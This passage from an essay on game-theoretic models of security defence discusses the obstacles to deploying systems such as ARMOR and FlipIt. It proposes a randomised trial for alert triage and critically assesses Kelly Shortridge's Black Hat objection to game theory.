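A second explanation is that solutions go out of date. ARMOR built a new game for each time slot from current traffic figures, and the airport's roads and terminals hardly ever changed. The alarm models have no such routine for updating. A company would have to redo the list of machines and routes as well as the numbers, and the exact honeypot solvers described earlier could handle networks of only about 17 machines. Sinha and colleagues add that FlipIt leaves out too much detail to guide the defence of a real network.

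Randomised advice may also be hard to defend to managers. After a breach, an executive will ask why nobody was checking the affected server, and saying that the computer picked another one is a poor answer even if the policy was sound. The paper on stealthy intruders considered only fixed placements, on the grounds that random ones are difficult to carry out. Police forces accepted randomness more readily. Pita and colleagues found security officials "extremely enthusiastic", because they already knew that people fall into patterns when they try to be unpredictable.

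Good documentation would probably help. The congressional auditors criticised officials for failing to record why they had chosen particular destinations, and for relying on judgement without a formal risk assessment, but did not object to the air marshals' random schedules. A game at least requires the defender to write down its estimates, which a manager can then show an auditor.

The lack of field trials is another obstacle, and perhaps the easiest to remove. Collins and colleagues did not review tests of models against real measurements because they regard measuring the inputs as an open problem. But Taylor and colleagues point out that researchers studying fraud and computer intrusion have some advantages over those studying airports. Attacks are much more frequent, companies hold data on known attacks, staff can often work out afterwards which alarms were false, and defenders can try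 several detection methods on the same live data.

A company could run a trial much like the one on the metro. It would randomly split the backlog of alerts its analysts can't clear into two groups. In one group, analysts would choose which alerts to open by their usual rule, and in the other they would choose at random, using probabilities calculated from a game. Hired testers could plant simulated attacks so that the company knew how many each group contained. The company wouldn't have to switch off any defences. The trial wouldn't measure deterrence, and the testers might behave differently from criminals, but it would show whether analysts find more attacks in the same hours of work when they use the game.

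Academic incentives may explain why such trials are rare, though the evidence is mostly circumstantial. Taylor and colleagues observe that computer scientists usually judge their work by running times and proofs of optimality, which may not show much about whether a deployed system helps. Galinkin similarly complains that authors stop at the equilibrium. Tambe's group had funding from the Department of Homeland Security and worked for years with the agencies that used its software. An and colleagues recall having to deal with several levels of the Coast Guard and answer practical questions that had little to do with their research. Researchers who need a new theorem for their next paper have little reason to take on that work.

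### Kelly Shortridge's objection

In *Big Game Theory Hunting*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Shortridge (2017) rejected the idea that game theory should dictate strategy. Traditional game theory, she argued, assumes "bug-free wetware", meaning human brains that never make mistakes. She also mocked its advice, including the main lesson of FlipIt, that a defender should move so fast that the attacker drops out. That advice is only useful if the defender knows how fast to move, which depends on the attacker's costs.

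Her main evidence was an experiment by Vladislav Veksler and Norbou Buchler on 200 consecutive security games against attackers who learned at different rates.

| Defender's strategy | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 10–25% |
| Random | 49.6% |
| Game theory | 50% |
| Model of how the attacker learns | 61–77% |

Shortridge concluded that random strategies are as good as game theory and that defenders should track what attackers learn. The first conclusion should hold when all the targets are worth about the same, because the equilibrium is then close to choosing uniformly at random. The two strategies differ when targets vary in value, as the terminals in Los Angeles did. The second conclusion holds only while the attacker remains predictable. A defender who plays the equilibrium mix gives up the chance to exploit an attacker's habits, but is protected against an attacker who has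 none or pretends to have them.

Shortridge's own method for tracking an attacker also needs care. After each success or failure, the defender updates its estimate of how much the attacker values an action. With a learning rate of 0.2, one success raises that value from 0 to 0.2, which Shortridge reads as making the attacker 20 per cent more likely to repeat the action. But the formula changes a payoff, and the defender needs a separate rule to turn payoffs into probabilities. Under the quantal response model, with a λ of 1 and one alternative worth 0, the chance of repeating the action would rise from 50 to 55 per cent.

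She also said that traditional game theory can't represent changing situations, but this is true only of the simplest games, since stochastic games do represent them. Another of her criticisms was that the Nash equilibrium assumes others' decisions don't affect you, but in an equilibrium each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies.

Her proposal is closer to game theory than the criticism suggests. She called game theory a language, useful for making defenders think about how an opponent will react. In her proposal, a team asks which assets attackers want, finds the easiest route to them, lists the defences on that route, and works out which route the attacker would take next. The team repeats this until every remaining route requires a zero-day, then adds rough probabilities. This resembles the loop that *CyGym* runs in software, but a few people do it on a whiteboard.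 It needs no payoff table, and the team can redraw the tree of routes after an incident to find where its reasoning failed.

The Coast Guard's experience in Boston supports this use of games. An and colleagues report that building the model made the Coast Guard re-examine its assumptions and, as a result, develop new patrol tactics and procedures. The benefit came from having to state what its targets were worth and what each patrol achieved, before anyone solved the game. The FlipIt advice to make cleaning easier is useful in the same way.

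A security team can therefore use a game to guide its judgement without following the computed probabilities exactly. But this justification makes the models harder to evaluate. If most of the benefit comes from listing targets, routes and likely responses, a careful discussion might achieve as much without computing an equilibrium. To find out, researchers could give one group of defenders only the map of targets and routes, give another group both the map and the computed strategy, and compare how well each does against the same attackers.
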